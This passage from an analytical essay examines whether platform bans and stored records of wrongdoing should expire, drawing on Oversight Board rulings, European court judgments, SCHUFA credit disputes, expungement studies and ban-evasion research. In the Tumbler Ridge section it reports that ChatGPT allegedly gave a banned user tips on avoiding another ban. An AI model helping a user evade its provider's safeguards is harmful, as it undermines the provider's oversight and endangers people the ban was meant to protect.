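The Board tests limits on speech against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a limit must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A measure is necessary only if nothing milder would work, so the Board asked whether a permanent ban was the "least intrusive means" of keeping the journalist safe. It concluded that the ban was, because the posts threatened her life, the account's large following made it more likely that someone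 would act on them, and the posts added nothing to public debate that could justify leaving them up. The account's owner had also kept breaking rules despite ten earlier restrictions, which the Board took as a sign that he had "no commitment to change his behavior".

These are good reasons to remove him immediately, and for much longer than 30 days. They are weaker reasons to keep him out in 2045, because the Board did not compare a permanent ban with, say, a five-year ban followed by a review. The ten restrictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each one only stopped him from livestreaming, so nobody knows how he would have reacted to a year without posting, and the Board doubted that livestreaming restrictions influence people who break the rules in ordinary posts. Meta also dealt with several of his violations only when staff reviewed the whole account, so he had fewer chances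 to learn from earlier penalties.

The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no option between banning a user permanently for an "egregious" violation and waiting for strikes to accumulate. The Board thought that, where there are mitigating factors, a long suspension with an end date might protect people just as well and keep rehabilitation possible. It pointed to the suspensions Meta uses for public figures during civil unrest. For ordinary violations on Instagram, it suggested putting users in a read-only mode for a set period, so that they can see posts but can't write any.

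The Board did not list the mitigating factors. Youth, a single threat made in anger, or a quick retraction could plausibly count, but none is evident in this case. The Board could therefore consistently uphold this ban and want a milder option for other people.

Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board made suggestions for the whole industry but no formal recommendations. It expects to make recommendations in later cases about accounts, and the first could come from the case it announced in December 2026, about the Iron Guard profile picture. When the Board took the journalist's case in January, Meta promised to implement the decision. The Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse, but after the ruling the timeline in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed Meta's implementation as "upcoming".

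The ban only partly protects the journalist. Criminologists call this kind of protection *incapacitation*, which means preventing offences by removing the opportunity, whether or not the offender changes. Prison does this far more thoroughly than a ban from one service. Some of the danger came from the banned man's followers, so his smaller audience on other platforms helps, but the ban does not stop him from stalking her.

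His return could also harm her even if he had reformed. The Board cites research in which 30% of the women journalists surveyed had censored themselves because of online attacks, and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. If the journalist stopped posting because he was back, his good behaviour would not undo that. Instagram could readmit him and permanently forbid him to contact or mention her, but she might reasonably doubt it would enforce the rule, since it missed the original threats. I expect many victims would feel the same way.

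### Deterrence

The Board also wanted Meta to take a "robust and deterrent" position against threats. A permanent ban might discourage other people from making threats even if the banned person has reformed, so evidence of reform does not rebut this argument.

The more people care about the distant future, the more a permanent ban deters them compared with a ten-year one. Suppose someone tempted to post a threat values each year of access 20% less than the year before. A permanent ban then takes away the equivalent of 5 years of access now (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), and a ten-year ban takes away about 4.5, or 89% as much. If he values each year only 5% less than the year before, the ten-year ban takes away 40% as much as the permanent one. Someone who posts threats in a rage is probably closer to the first case, and a professional fraudster to the second.

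Daniel Nagin reviewed the criminological evidence in "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century" (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Meta did not act on the bullseye posts until the journalist complained to employees she knew, and it identified the threats only on a second review. Anyone who saw the posts stay up could conclude that Meta tolerated them. Faster detection would probably have deterred more people than a longer ban. Longer suspensions reduced reoffending only slightly in Roblox's experiments, which is consistent with this, but the experiments tested suspensions of days and did not measure the effect on onlookers.

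A permanent ban can also make the person it excludes harder to deter, because he has nothing left to lose on that service. If he could apply to return after five years, provided he had not opened other accounts in the meantime, he would have a reason to stay away.

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

When a service decides whether to readmit someone, it can make the mistake of keeping out a person who would have behaved well or letting in a person who does harm. Let *B* be the benefit of readmitting someone who behaves well, *H* the harm if they don't, and *p* the chance that they don't. Readmission does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

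If a seller's next fraud would do three times as much harm as his honest return would do good, the marketplace should readmit him when his risk of reoffending is below 25%. If the harm is a murder and counts 1,000 times as much as the benefit, the risk has to be below about 0.1%, and no file on a banned user could show that it is that low. A service could therefore accept that nearly everyone it bans for death threats is harmless ten years later and still refuse to readmit any of them.

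One reply is that *H* should include only harm that the ban would prevent. If half the people who intend harm would get back in anyway, or do the same thing elsewhere, *H* falls by half. But the acceptable risk rises only to about 0.2%, so this makes little difference in the most serious cases.

Reducing the harm that a returning user can do helps more. A man who threatened strangers by private message could get back an account that can't send messages, and a man who groomed children could permanently lose access to anything that connects him with children. In such cases, the argument for permanent exclusion supports permanently removing the dangerous feature, but not necessarily the whole account. This would not work for every offender, because a stalker could use even a read-only account to find out where his victim will be.

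### The cost of reviewing millions of bans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. If Anthropic later spent ten minutes reviewing each ban, it would need about 270 reviewers to keep up, assuming each worked 900 hours every six months, as in the earlier estimate for Meta. It would need about ten if it reviewed bans only on request and received as many requests as it had appeals.

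The cost of reviews is therefore a good reason not to review every ban automatically, but it is a weak reason to refuse all requests for review. It is an even weaker reason to oppose bans that expire, because they need no reviewer, although a service would have to deal with anyone who came back and broke the rules again.

Many banned accounts also have nothing to do with reform. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* includes opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, and someone who did only that has no dangerous habit to give up. Other accounts are scripted and disposable. Skeadas and colleagues argue that account holders "earn" procedural protection through the human effort they put into an account, which scripted accounts lack. A company can permanently close 10,000 of these accounts without wronging anyone. The person who wrote the script may reform,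 but would need only one account to demonstrate that.

Criminals can buy accounts that look established, so an account's history is an imperfect test. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 11,457 accounts advertised for sale and found that only about 20% had gone offline. The share was 48% on TikTok and Instagram but 5% on YouTube and Facebook. These figures may overstate how many accounts the platforms removed, because they include accounts that scammers took down themselves.

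### Cheap pseudonyms

A ban protects people only if it keeps the offender out. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens to a community when anyone can get a new identity for free. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, again and again, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
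| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see what each name has done. If people can't change their names, they can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if they can change names freely, a cheat can take the payoff of 2 and come back in the next round as a stranger. As long as the others trust strangers, the cheat gains by doing this every round.

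A community can protect itself from people who misbehave and return under a new name by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a good record of their own. Anyone who takes a new name has to go through this again, so people prefer to keep their old one. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately.

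These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. If a fraction *α* of the members leaves each round and new people replace them, the best average payoff is about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*). When a tenth leave each round, that is about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated.

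When people can easily create new identities, the length of a ban hardly matters to someone willing to evade it, because they can return the next day either way. An expiry date helps only people who obey the ban, so a permanent ban keeps out only those who are honest about who they are.

In practice, people who start over with a new identity usually lose something. The man who threatened the journalist lost more than 70,000 followers, and a new account would not have brought them back. Services can also discourage repeat offenders by charging an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat could exclude an honest person who is poor.

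Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary would give each person only one pseudonym per community, using encryption so that it never learned which pseudonym belonged to whom. Members could then trust newcomers without knowing their real names. Some AI companies now use ordinary identity checks, which offer less privacy. According to a copy of a company help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), Anthropic was introducing them for "a few use cases".

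A service that can recognise everyone it has ever banned can enforce a ban for life. Someone banned at 16 could no longer start again at 26 with a new email address. Better identification therefore strengthens the case for giving bans an end date or a review.

### How banned users get back in

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) was the first data-driven study of people who return under a new account after a ban. The researchers used groups of Wikipedia accounts that moderators had traced to the same person and took from each group the first case in which a new account followed a ban, for a total of 8,551 pairs of accounts.

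Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban. The new accounts typically lasted three and a half days before moderators banned them too, compared with 18 days for the originals. However, 31.8% lasted longer than the account they replaced. The people behind these accounts swore less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones.

The researchers also trained classifiers to catch evaders from the pages they edited and the way they wrote. After a new account's first three edits, the classifier could distinguish evaders from ordinary newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. But evaders are rare, and the researchers' test data had 57 ordinary newcomers for every evader. At that ratio, if a classifier like this caught 60% of evaders and wrongly flagged 10% of other newcomers, about nine in ten of the people it flagged would be innocent. If the service automatically banned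 everyone flagged, those innocent newcomers would be banned for life.

Niverthi and colleagues included only evaders who misbehaved again and got caught, so the study can't show how many evaders reform. Someone who returned under a new name and edited helpfully for ten years would be excellent evidence that a permanent ban was unnecessary, but would not appear in the data. The study also cites a Reddit figure that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders.

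Another argument for permanent bans is that offenders can simply wait out a temporary one. Marcus, who still thinks the women he threatened deserved it, could wait for his ten-year ban to end. The Wikipedia figures suggest that many determined offenders return quickly instead of waiting, so those who do sit out a long ban may be less dangerous on average than the whole group the service banned. But editing an encyclopedia is very different from pursuing a particular woman, and a man fixated on one person may be willing to wait for years.

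This is a good argument against automatic expiry after violent threats, but a weaker one against review, because a reviewer can refuse to readmit Marcus. But if his file looks the same as a reformed man's, the reviewer can keep Marcus out only by refusing both. That is unfair to the reformed man, but readmitting both would put the women Marcus might threaten at risk.

### A banned ChatGPT user who returned

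On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the attacker's account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who came back missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public.

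OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for the company's failure to alert police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). In September, *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026).

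O'Leary did not describe in the letter how the attacker used her second account, so we can't tell from it whether keeping her out would have prevented the attack. A longer ban would have made no difference, because she was already evading one that OpenAI had imposed only eight months before the attack. Better detection or a call to the police might have helped. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for contacting police, and that it would now report the account it banned in June 2025.

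OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. That is reasonable for someone who may be planning a murder, but it also does much more harm when the company makes a mistake. People discuss violence with chatbots for many innocent reasons, such as writing a thriller, so a human reviewer should check the context before a company excludes someone this completely.

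### Which bans could have no end date

A permanent ban is easiest to defend when another offence could do grave, irreversible harm, as with credible death threats, the sexual exploitation of children or plans for mass violence. Selling counterfeit handbags, spamming and most insults don't meet that standard, because a service can refund buyers, delete posts or ban the person again.

The evidence also has to be much stronger than a classifier's score. A human reviewer should establish that the account's owner wrote the post, not someone who had taken over the account. The reviewer should also check that the threat was meant seriously, since the Board has protected political slogans that use violent language figuratively. Finally, the service should have tried a penalty that restricted the same behaviour, unless doing so would have left somebody in danger.

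Even these bans should be open to periodic review. They are justified mainly because the person is still dangerous, which can change through illness, old age or reform. New evidence can also show that the service banned the wrong person. *Vinter* requires such reviews even for murderers serving life sentences. Reviews would be manageable because few bans would meet the standard, and the service could require the banned person to make the case for returning.

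The most serious objection is that reviews could hurt victims. The journalist should not have to relive the threats every few years because the man who made them has asked for a review. A service could reject weak requests without telling her, and ask for her views only if it was seriously considering letting him back. If she still feared him for good reason, that could be enough to keep the ban.

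## How long a record may be kept

The record of a penalty can still affect decisions after the penalty ends. Suppose a delivery company bans a courier for two years for faking deliveries, then lets him return. Its fraud software still uses "previously banned" as an input, so a single complaint gets him suspended again, whereas a courier with a clean history would get a warning.

An organisation can treat an old record in several ways:

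| Treatment | What happens to the record | Who can still use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The organisation erases it, or removes everything that links it to the person | Nobody |
| Sealing | The organisation keeps it but hides it from most people who ask | Usually police, courts and some employers |
| Use bar | The organisation keeps it but may not base certain decisions on it | Anyone with access, for the remaining purposes |

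Deletion protects the person best, provided nobody else has a copy. But it can't be undone, and it may destroy evidence that would later have cleared someone. Sealing fails if a newspaper or a background-check company has already copied the record. A rule against using the record is hard for outsiders to check. A manager who has read about a conviction can't easily ignore it, and software can sometimes infer a fact it isn't allowed to use. If the delivery company removed the "previously banned" input, its model could still infer the ban from the two-year gap in the courier's deliveries.

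### Storage limits in the GDPR

The main European rule is storage limitation, set out in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR. An organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The article does not set a limit in years. It allows longer storage for public archives, research and statistics if safeguards are in place.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased. It applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data, when it processed them unlawfully, or when the person objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The right does not cover data that an organisation needs for freedom of expression, a legal duty, public health, archives and research, or legal claims.

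These rules do little for someone under a permanent ban. If he asks a platform to erase his email address and phone number, it can reply that it needs them to recognise him if he comes back, and a permanent ban makes that need permanent. He would have to show that the ban itself is unjustified, or object under Article 21, which would require the platform to show compelling grounds for keeping the data. The right to object applies only if the platform's legal basis is its "legitimate interests" or a public task, and not, for instance, its contract with him.

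Once a ban has ended, the platform no longer needs the record to enforce it. The platform has to give another reason for keeping the record, such as detecting repeat offences, and that reason may justify keeping only some of the information for a shorter time.

### Police records kept until death

Courts have examined indefinite storage most closely in cases about police records. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered two people who had been arrested in England but not convicted. Police arrested S. at age 11 for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper after he and his partner reconciled. The police kept both people's fingerprints and DNA, and English law set no limit on how long they could do so.

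The Court held unanimously that this violated the right to private life, because the police could keep such data from any suspect, regardless of age or the seriousness of the alleged offence. The Court did not decide how long police could keep data from convicted people.

Fergus Gaughran, one of those people, pleaded guilty to drink-driving in Northern Ireland in 2008 and received a £50 fine and a one-year driving ban. The police intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the Court again found a violation, because the police took no account of how serious his offence was and he had no real way to get a review. It did not rule out indefinite storage for everyone with a conviction, so a state might comply by adding proper reviews without setting a maximum period.

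The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applies different law but has reached a similar position. Its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), in Case C-118/22, concerned NG, a Bulgarian man who received a one-year suspended sentence for failing to tell the truth as a witness. In March 2020, after he had gone long enough without a new offence, Bulgarian law erased his conviction. He then asked the police to remove him from their records. They refused because the law let them remove people for reasons such as acquittal or death, but not rehabilitation. They would keep his fingerprints, photograph and DNA for the rest of his life.

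The CJEU ruled that EU law forbids police from keeping data until death on everyone convicted of an intentional offence, unless police must periodically review whether they still need the data and people can have it erased once it is no longer needed. The court reasoned that people with convictions do not all pose the same risk, and that the seriousness of the offence and the absence of later offences both matter. The arrest studies described earlier support this reasoning.

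But NG's rehabilitation did not automatically entitle him to erasure. The CJEU said police records serve a different purpose from criminal records, because old fingerprints can help solve a later crime or clear an innocent person. His years without an offence could be a reason to shorten the storage period. The CJEU accepted that storage until death might be strictly necessary for serious crimes. It left the Bulgarian court to decide NG's case.

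A later ruling shows how much discretion this leaves to the police. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-57/23* (2025) concerned a Czech official, later convicted of misconduct in office, who had objected when police took his fingerprints and a cheek swab. A Czech court had ordered the police to erase the data. The CJEU held that national law need not set a maximum storage period if it sets deadlines for periodic reviews and the police assess at each review whether keeping the data is strictly necessary. The police may make that assessment under their own internal rules. They must erase the data if they find that keeping it is no longer strictly necessary, as eucrim's *ECJ* explains.

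This gives people a right to have their records reviewed, but not a right to have them expire. It is better than what Bulgaria offered NG, but the police make the decision, and they have little reason to delete data that are useful mainly to them.

### SCHUFA and discharged debts

Credit agencies have had to accept a firmer limit. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, collects information about people's debts and sells scores to lenders. German courts can release insolvent people from debts they could not pay. A public register shows this discharge for six months, but SCHUFA kept a copy of the record for three years, following a code of conduct drafted by the industry and approved by a regulator.

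Two people asked SCHUFA to delete their entries, and the data protection regulator in Hesse declined to order the deletion. When their cases reached the CJEU, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that SCHUFA could not keep the entries for longer than the public register did. A discharge is meant to let a person "re-enter economic life", which would be difficult if lenders still counted it against them. The industry's code did not change the outcome, because it cannot override the GDPR.

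The ruling limits how far copying can make a record permanent. It also requires SCHUFA to show overriding grounds for keeping an entry if the person objects to it. The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA could hold a copy at all during the first six months, when lenders can check the register themselves.

On the same day, in Case C-634/21, the CJEU decided that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency therefore can't avoid responsibility for the effect of an old entry just because the lender makes the final decision. According to DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, the CJEU left the German court to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

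People may still struggle to find out how much an old entry hurt them. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden for new hearings on how fully SCHUFA must explain its scores.

### Debts that people paid late

Most people with a bad credit history have not been through insolvency. heise online's *Credit data storage* describes an unnamed plaintiff who fell behind on three debts between 2019 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late. SCHUFA kept the debts on record and told companies that the risk of default was "very critical".

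In April 2025, an appeal court in Cologne awarded €500 to a plaintiff whose paid debts SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had kept on record. The court reasoned that SCHUFA had to delete an entry once the person proved that they had paid, because Germany's public register of debtors does so. According to 2B Advice's *Schufa ruling* (2025), SCHUFA had cited its own studies, which found a higher risk of new payment problems even three years after someone settled a debt.

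The Federal Court of Justice overturned the Cologne ruling in December 2025. SCHUFA had received the information from the creditors, not a public register, so it had not prolonged a public entry by copying it. The court considered the industry's revised code generally appropriate. Under that code, an agency may keep a settled debt on file for three years, or for 18 months if it was the person's only one and the creditor reported payment within 100 days. People can still argue for a shorter period in special circumstances, and the Cologne court must now decide whether the plaintiff has any.

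Such circumstances will probably be rare. In January 2026, a Munich appeal court considered the case of a man who said that banks refused him loans because of his entry. The judges called this a normal consequence of an entry and so no reason to delete it early (OLG München, *Speicherung von Informationen über erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei einer Wirtschaftsauskunftei*, 2026). A creditor had first reported his debt in 2008, and he paid it in September 2022. The three years began only when he paid, so the agency was not due to delete the entry until September 2025, more than 17 years after the first report.

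The combined result looks odd, because someone whom a court releases from €40,000 of unpaid debt has a clean file six months later, while someone who pays a €460 bill in full, years late, has to wait three years. In *Geltendmachung eines Anspruchs auf Löschung von Daten einer Wirtshaftsauskunftei* (2025), the same Munich court, OLG München, had already tried to justify the difference. It pointed out that a discharge normally follows three years of supervised good conduct, and that afterwards the person has no old debts, so a lender can judge them by their income. On that view, both people wait about three years, but the discharged debtor does so before the six months begin.

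The evidence for choosing three years is less convincing. In the 2025 Munich case, the agency submitted an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG. According to KPMG, with a three-year storage period the people affected were ten times as likely to have a new payment problem as with a six-month period, and eight times as likely as with a two-year period. A storage period can't itself make people default, so it is unclear what these figures compare. The ruling also doesn't include the underlying rates, and a tenfold increase from 0.5% would matter much less than one from 5%.

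An agency can also reduce the weight of a record before deleting it. SCHUFA's new score has a maximum of 999 points, according to PwC Legal, a law firm. Someone with no payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. Erased entries drop out of the score automatically, as the Munich court noted, so the person should gain another 112 points when the three years are up, although their risk does not fall that much overnight. SCHUFA could make this change more gradual only by restoring more points earlier, when the risk appears higher in its own data.

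### When the clock starts

Other laws also set fixed terms. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how long credit agencies may report most negative information. In England and Wales, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 makes many convictions "spent" after a time, so people need not mention them when they apply for most jobs. These are some of the terms for adults, with Germany's for comparison:

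| Record | How long it counts | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US: debt sent to collection | 7 years | 180 days after the person fell behind |
| US: bankruptcy | 10 years | The court's order |
| Germany: settled debt | 3 years, or 18 months | Payment |
| England and Wales: prison for up to 1 year | 1 year | End of the sentence |
| England and Wales: more than 1 year, up to 4 | 4 years | End of the sentence |
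| England and Wales: more than 4 years | 7 years, but never for some serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences | End of the sentence |

The date a retention period starts matters as much as its length. Suppose someone falls behind on a loan in January 2020 and settles it in January 2022. Germany rewards payment by deleting the entry three years after settlement, in January 2025. If the borrower never pays, those three years never begin. In the United States the entry stays until about July 2027 whether or not the borrower pays, which protects people who can't.

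Neither the American nor the English law guarantees deletion. US agencies may still report a person's old debts when that person applies for a loan of $150,000 or more, or a job that pays at least $75,000, and federal law lets them report convictions forever. In England and Wales, the police keep spent convictions on their computer until the person would turn 100, and employers hiring for work with children can still see many of them. A nurse may therefore have to explain a conviction that an accountant's employer would never learn about. This is defensible when the old offence is relevant to the job, but it means a spent conviction can still end someone's career.

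### Few people apply to have a record sealed

American states have their own laws on sealing convictions, which many call expungement. Traditionally, people had to petition a court. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, studied this process in Michigan using complete criminal records and employment data. They found that only 6.5% of legally eligible people obtained expungement within five years of becoming eligible.

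The eligible group was already small. At the time, Michigan required a five-year wait and excluded anyone with more than one conviction, even if the convictions came from the same incident, according to Law360's *Research Boosts Push For Automatic Expungements*. The low figure is a warning for any platform that plans to lift bans only on request, although filling in an online form is easier than petitioning a court.

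People who obtained expungement in Michigan had very low rates of later crime, which compared favourably with those of the general population. This suggests that the state was not hiding the records of a dangerous group. It doesn't show that expungement reduced their offending, because these people had one conviction, had waited for years, had taken the trouble to apply and had satisfied a judge.

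Their wages also rose by more than 22% within a year, compared with their previous trend. Most of the increase came from unemployed people finding jobs and people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid jobs. Some may have applied because they were about to look for work, in which case their wages would have risen somewhat anyway.

Under "clean slate" laws, state software searches records for eligible convictions and seals them, so people don't have to apply. Pennsylvania passed such a law in 2018, followed by Utah, California and New Jersey in 2019 and Michigan in 2020, according to a 2021 presentation by Prescott and Starr. Michigan's automatic sealing began in 2023. It covers many misdemeanours seven years after sentencing and some felonies after ten years.

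Automatic sealing will probably have a smaller average effect on wages than Prescott and Starr found, because it includes people who aren't looking for work and people who don't know their record has been sealed. Someone who doesn't know may keep disclosing the conviction or not apply for jobs because of it. A state therefore needs to tell people when it seals their record, and the law has to give the change legal effect. Starr (2021) noted that Arizona, which then had no expungement, let people "set aside" a conviction without sealing it or giving them the right not to disclose it. Arizona has since introduced sealing by petition.

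### Credit repair in China

In China, removal depends more on what the person or company does afterwards. Public authorities publish records of what they call dishonest behaviour, such as breaking business regulations, and these records can make it harder to get loans or public contracts. Under "credit repair", the person or company corrects the behaviour and applies to have the entry removed. When the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued trial rules in January 2023, it said the system did not aim to "abandon" anyone permanently, according to China Justice Observer (2023).

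The government has since tried to make the process more uniform. gov.cn's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) describes a June 2025 plan under which a single website, Credit China, accepts every application. The NDRC issued permanent rules in November 2025, which took effect on 1 April 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*.

China's central bank keeps separate records of people's loans. On 22 December 2025 it announced a one-time scheme for overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. People who repaid in full by the end of March 2026 would have the entries removed from their credit reports without applying. By late April, more than a million people and businesses in the Beijing area had cleared their records, according to GMT8 Press' *over one million entities have successfully eliminated their bad credit records* (2026). That figure is a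 total, not a rate, so it can't be compared directly with results in Michigan, where petitions reached few of the people they were meant for.

Credit repair works best when the person can undo the wrong. A borrower can repay a debt, a company can file its missing accounts, and an official can check that they did. Lena, who sold counterfeit handbags, could refund her buyers, but Marcus can't take back the threats he sent. Credit repair also tests compliance more than reform, since somebody may pay a fine only to get off the list. It also depends on whether the authorities were right about what was dishonest.

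### When forgetting improves incentives

Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, built a model to find out when deleting old defaults could be worthwhile, even though deletion seems bound to make borrowers careless because default then has milder consequences for them. In the model, entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly to pay for risky projects. Lenders can't see who is naturally a good risk or how hard anyone is working, so they rely on each borrower's history.

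An invented example shows the two opposing effects. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow €10,000 for a year. Ninety have never defaulted, and each has a 2% chance of defaulting on this loan. The other ten have an old default on record, and each has a 20% chance. Lenders lose the whole loan when someone defaults, have no other costs and aim only to break even.

| | Interest if lenders see the old defaults | Interest if they don't |
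| --- | --- | --- |
| No default (90 people) | €204 | €395 |
| Old default (10 people) | €2,500 | €395 |

If lenders can see the defaults, the ten have little to lose by defaulting again, because their reputation is already ruined. After deletion, they have a reputation to protect, since another default would raise their interest from €395 to €2,500. An early version of *Bankruptcy* explains this gain by saying that mixing riskier borrowers with safer ones makes it more attractive to work hard. But the other 90 now have less incentive to avoid a default, because they know it would hurt them only for a limited time.

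In the 2007 version, Elul and Gottardi show that some forgetting is optimal if borrowers care enough about the future and a lack of effort is not too wasteful. Such borrowers value a restored reputation more because they expect to use it for longer. If a lack of effort is very wasteful for society, the law should not risk encouraging it before the first default by promising to forget that default.

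They also show that no lender would voluntarily forget old defaults, so the government has to require it. In the example, a lender that ignored old defaults would charge everyone €395. A rival that used them could attract all 90 safe borrowers by offering them €204. The first lender would be left with the ten risky borrowers and would lose money. Online services may face a milder version of this problem. A marketplace that forgets old fraud before its competitors do may attract sellers whom the others still exclude, even if every marketplace would gain from a common time limit.

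### Who pays for a clean slate

In the same example, people who have always paid on time each pay €191 more so that lenders can charge the others less. After the December 2025 ruling, SCHUFA likewise objected that without its data, consumers would get fewer loans and pay more interest (heise online).

This cost depends on when the record is deleted. If the ten former defaulters' risk has fallen from 20% to 4% by then, the common price is only €225 and the others pay €21 more. That favours deleting the record once most of the difference in risk has gone, rather than as soon as the debt is settled. But until then, people who recovered quickly go on paying for a risk they no longer pose.

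David Musto, in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), followed Americans whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit files after ten years. Their scores jumped and they obtained more credit, but they later defaulted more often than their new scores implied, so the ten-year-old bankruptcies still had some value for predicting default.

Evidence from Sweden supports both longer and shorter retention. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2014), by Marieke Bos and Leonard Nakamura, used a change in how soon Swedish credit bureaus deleted missed payments, and found that banks tightened lending standards when they expected to lose the information earlier. But employers also look at these records, so a study that counted only loans would miss the harm to employment. Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman (2018) estimated that an extra year with a bad credit record reduced employment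 among the Swedes they studied by three percentage points.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Chile, which in 2012 made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman et al., 2018) compared people who looked safer to lenders after the deletion with people who looked riskier. Borrowing rose by 11.8% in the first group and fell by 6.4% in the second, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Poorer borrowers with short credit histories and no defaults lost the most, because they could no longer show lenders that they had not defaulted.

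Chile deleted small defaults regardless of how recent they were, so the result is weaker evidence about a law that deletes entries only after they have lost most of their value. But it does undermine the idea that only banks bear the cost of deletion.

Employers can react in a similar way. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards (Agan and Starr, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, 2018). Without an answer to the question, employers seem to have used race to guess who had a record. Laws against discrimination should prevent this, but they are hard to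 enforce when an employer just doesn't call an applicant back.

### Recognising repeat offenders

A platform has reasons to keep old records. If it deletes every violation after a year, someone who grooms a child every two years looks like a first-time offender each time. To detect ban evasion, it also has to keep something that identifies the people it has banned.

This is a strong argument for keeping some records, but not for keeping all of them for the same time. In NG's case, the CJEU accepted that police can have good reasons to hold data after a conviction has lapsed, but it rejected a single period for every offence. By the same reasoning, a platform might keep a record of grooming for decades and a record of spam for a year. The ruling applied a directive on police data, so it does not bind platforms, but the GDPR also allows personal data to be kept only as long as its purpose requires.

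Recognising a banned user also takes much less information than deciding whether to ban them. To enforce a ban, a platform could keep a scrambled version of the person's phone number, the type of violation and the date, and delete their messages and photographs. The platform would also need a secret key to protect the number, because without one a computer could try every possible phone number until one matched. This record would still be personal data under the GDPR. The user might need the messages and photographs to contest the ban, so the platform should keep them at least until the time for an appeal has passed.

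Deleting records is harder to reconcile with research, because measuring how many people reform requires following them for years. Deletion removes the records needed to do that, as sealing did in Blumstein and Nakamura's New York data. Anonymous totals could show how many accounts a platform banned, but not whether the same person broke the rules again six years later.

SCHUFA is now in a dispute over this. Drawing on reporting by the German media organisations NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Ernicke writes in *Schufa* that the company keeps expired entries on loans, accounts and defaults in a separate dataset. SCHUFA says it uses them to calculate what score a person would have had in the past and to check whether that score would have predicted their later payment problems. It says it does not use them to rate anyone today.

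Hartmann (2026) reports in *Lange Speicherung von Daten* that an Austrian digital rights association is preparing a collective action over SCHUFA's data storage, which SCHUFA maintains is lawful. Critics want the data deleted, and Rhein-Zeitung asks in the headline of *Streit um historische Schufa-Daten* (2026) whether this is a "shadow database". SCHUFA's purpose of testing its scores is legitimate, since an untested score could treat millions of people unfairly. But people can't check for themselves that nobody uses their expired entries, and the data could leak or SCHUFA could later change its policy. SCHUFA could reduce those risks by replacing names with codes, testing on a sample rather than the whole population, and having an outside auditor check who has access.

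## Designing penalties that can end

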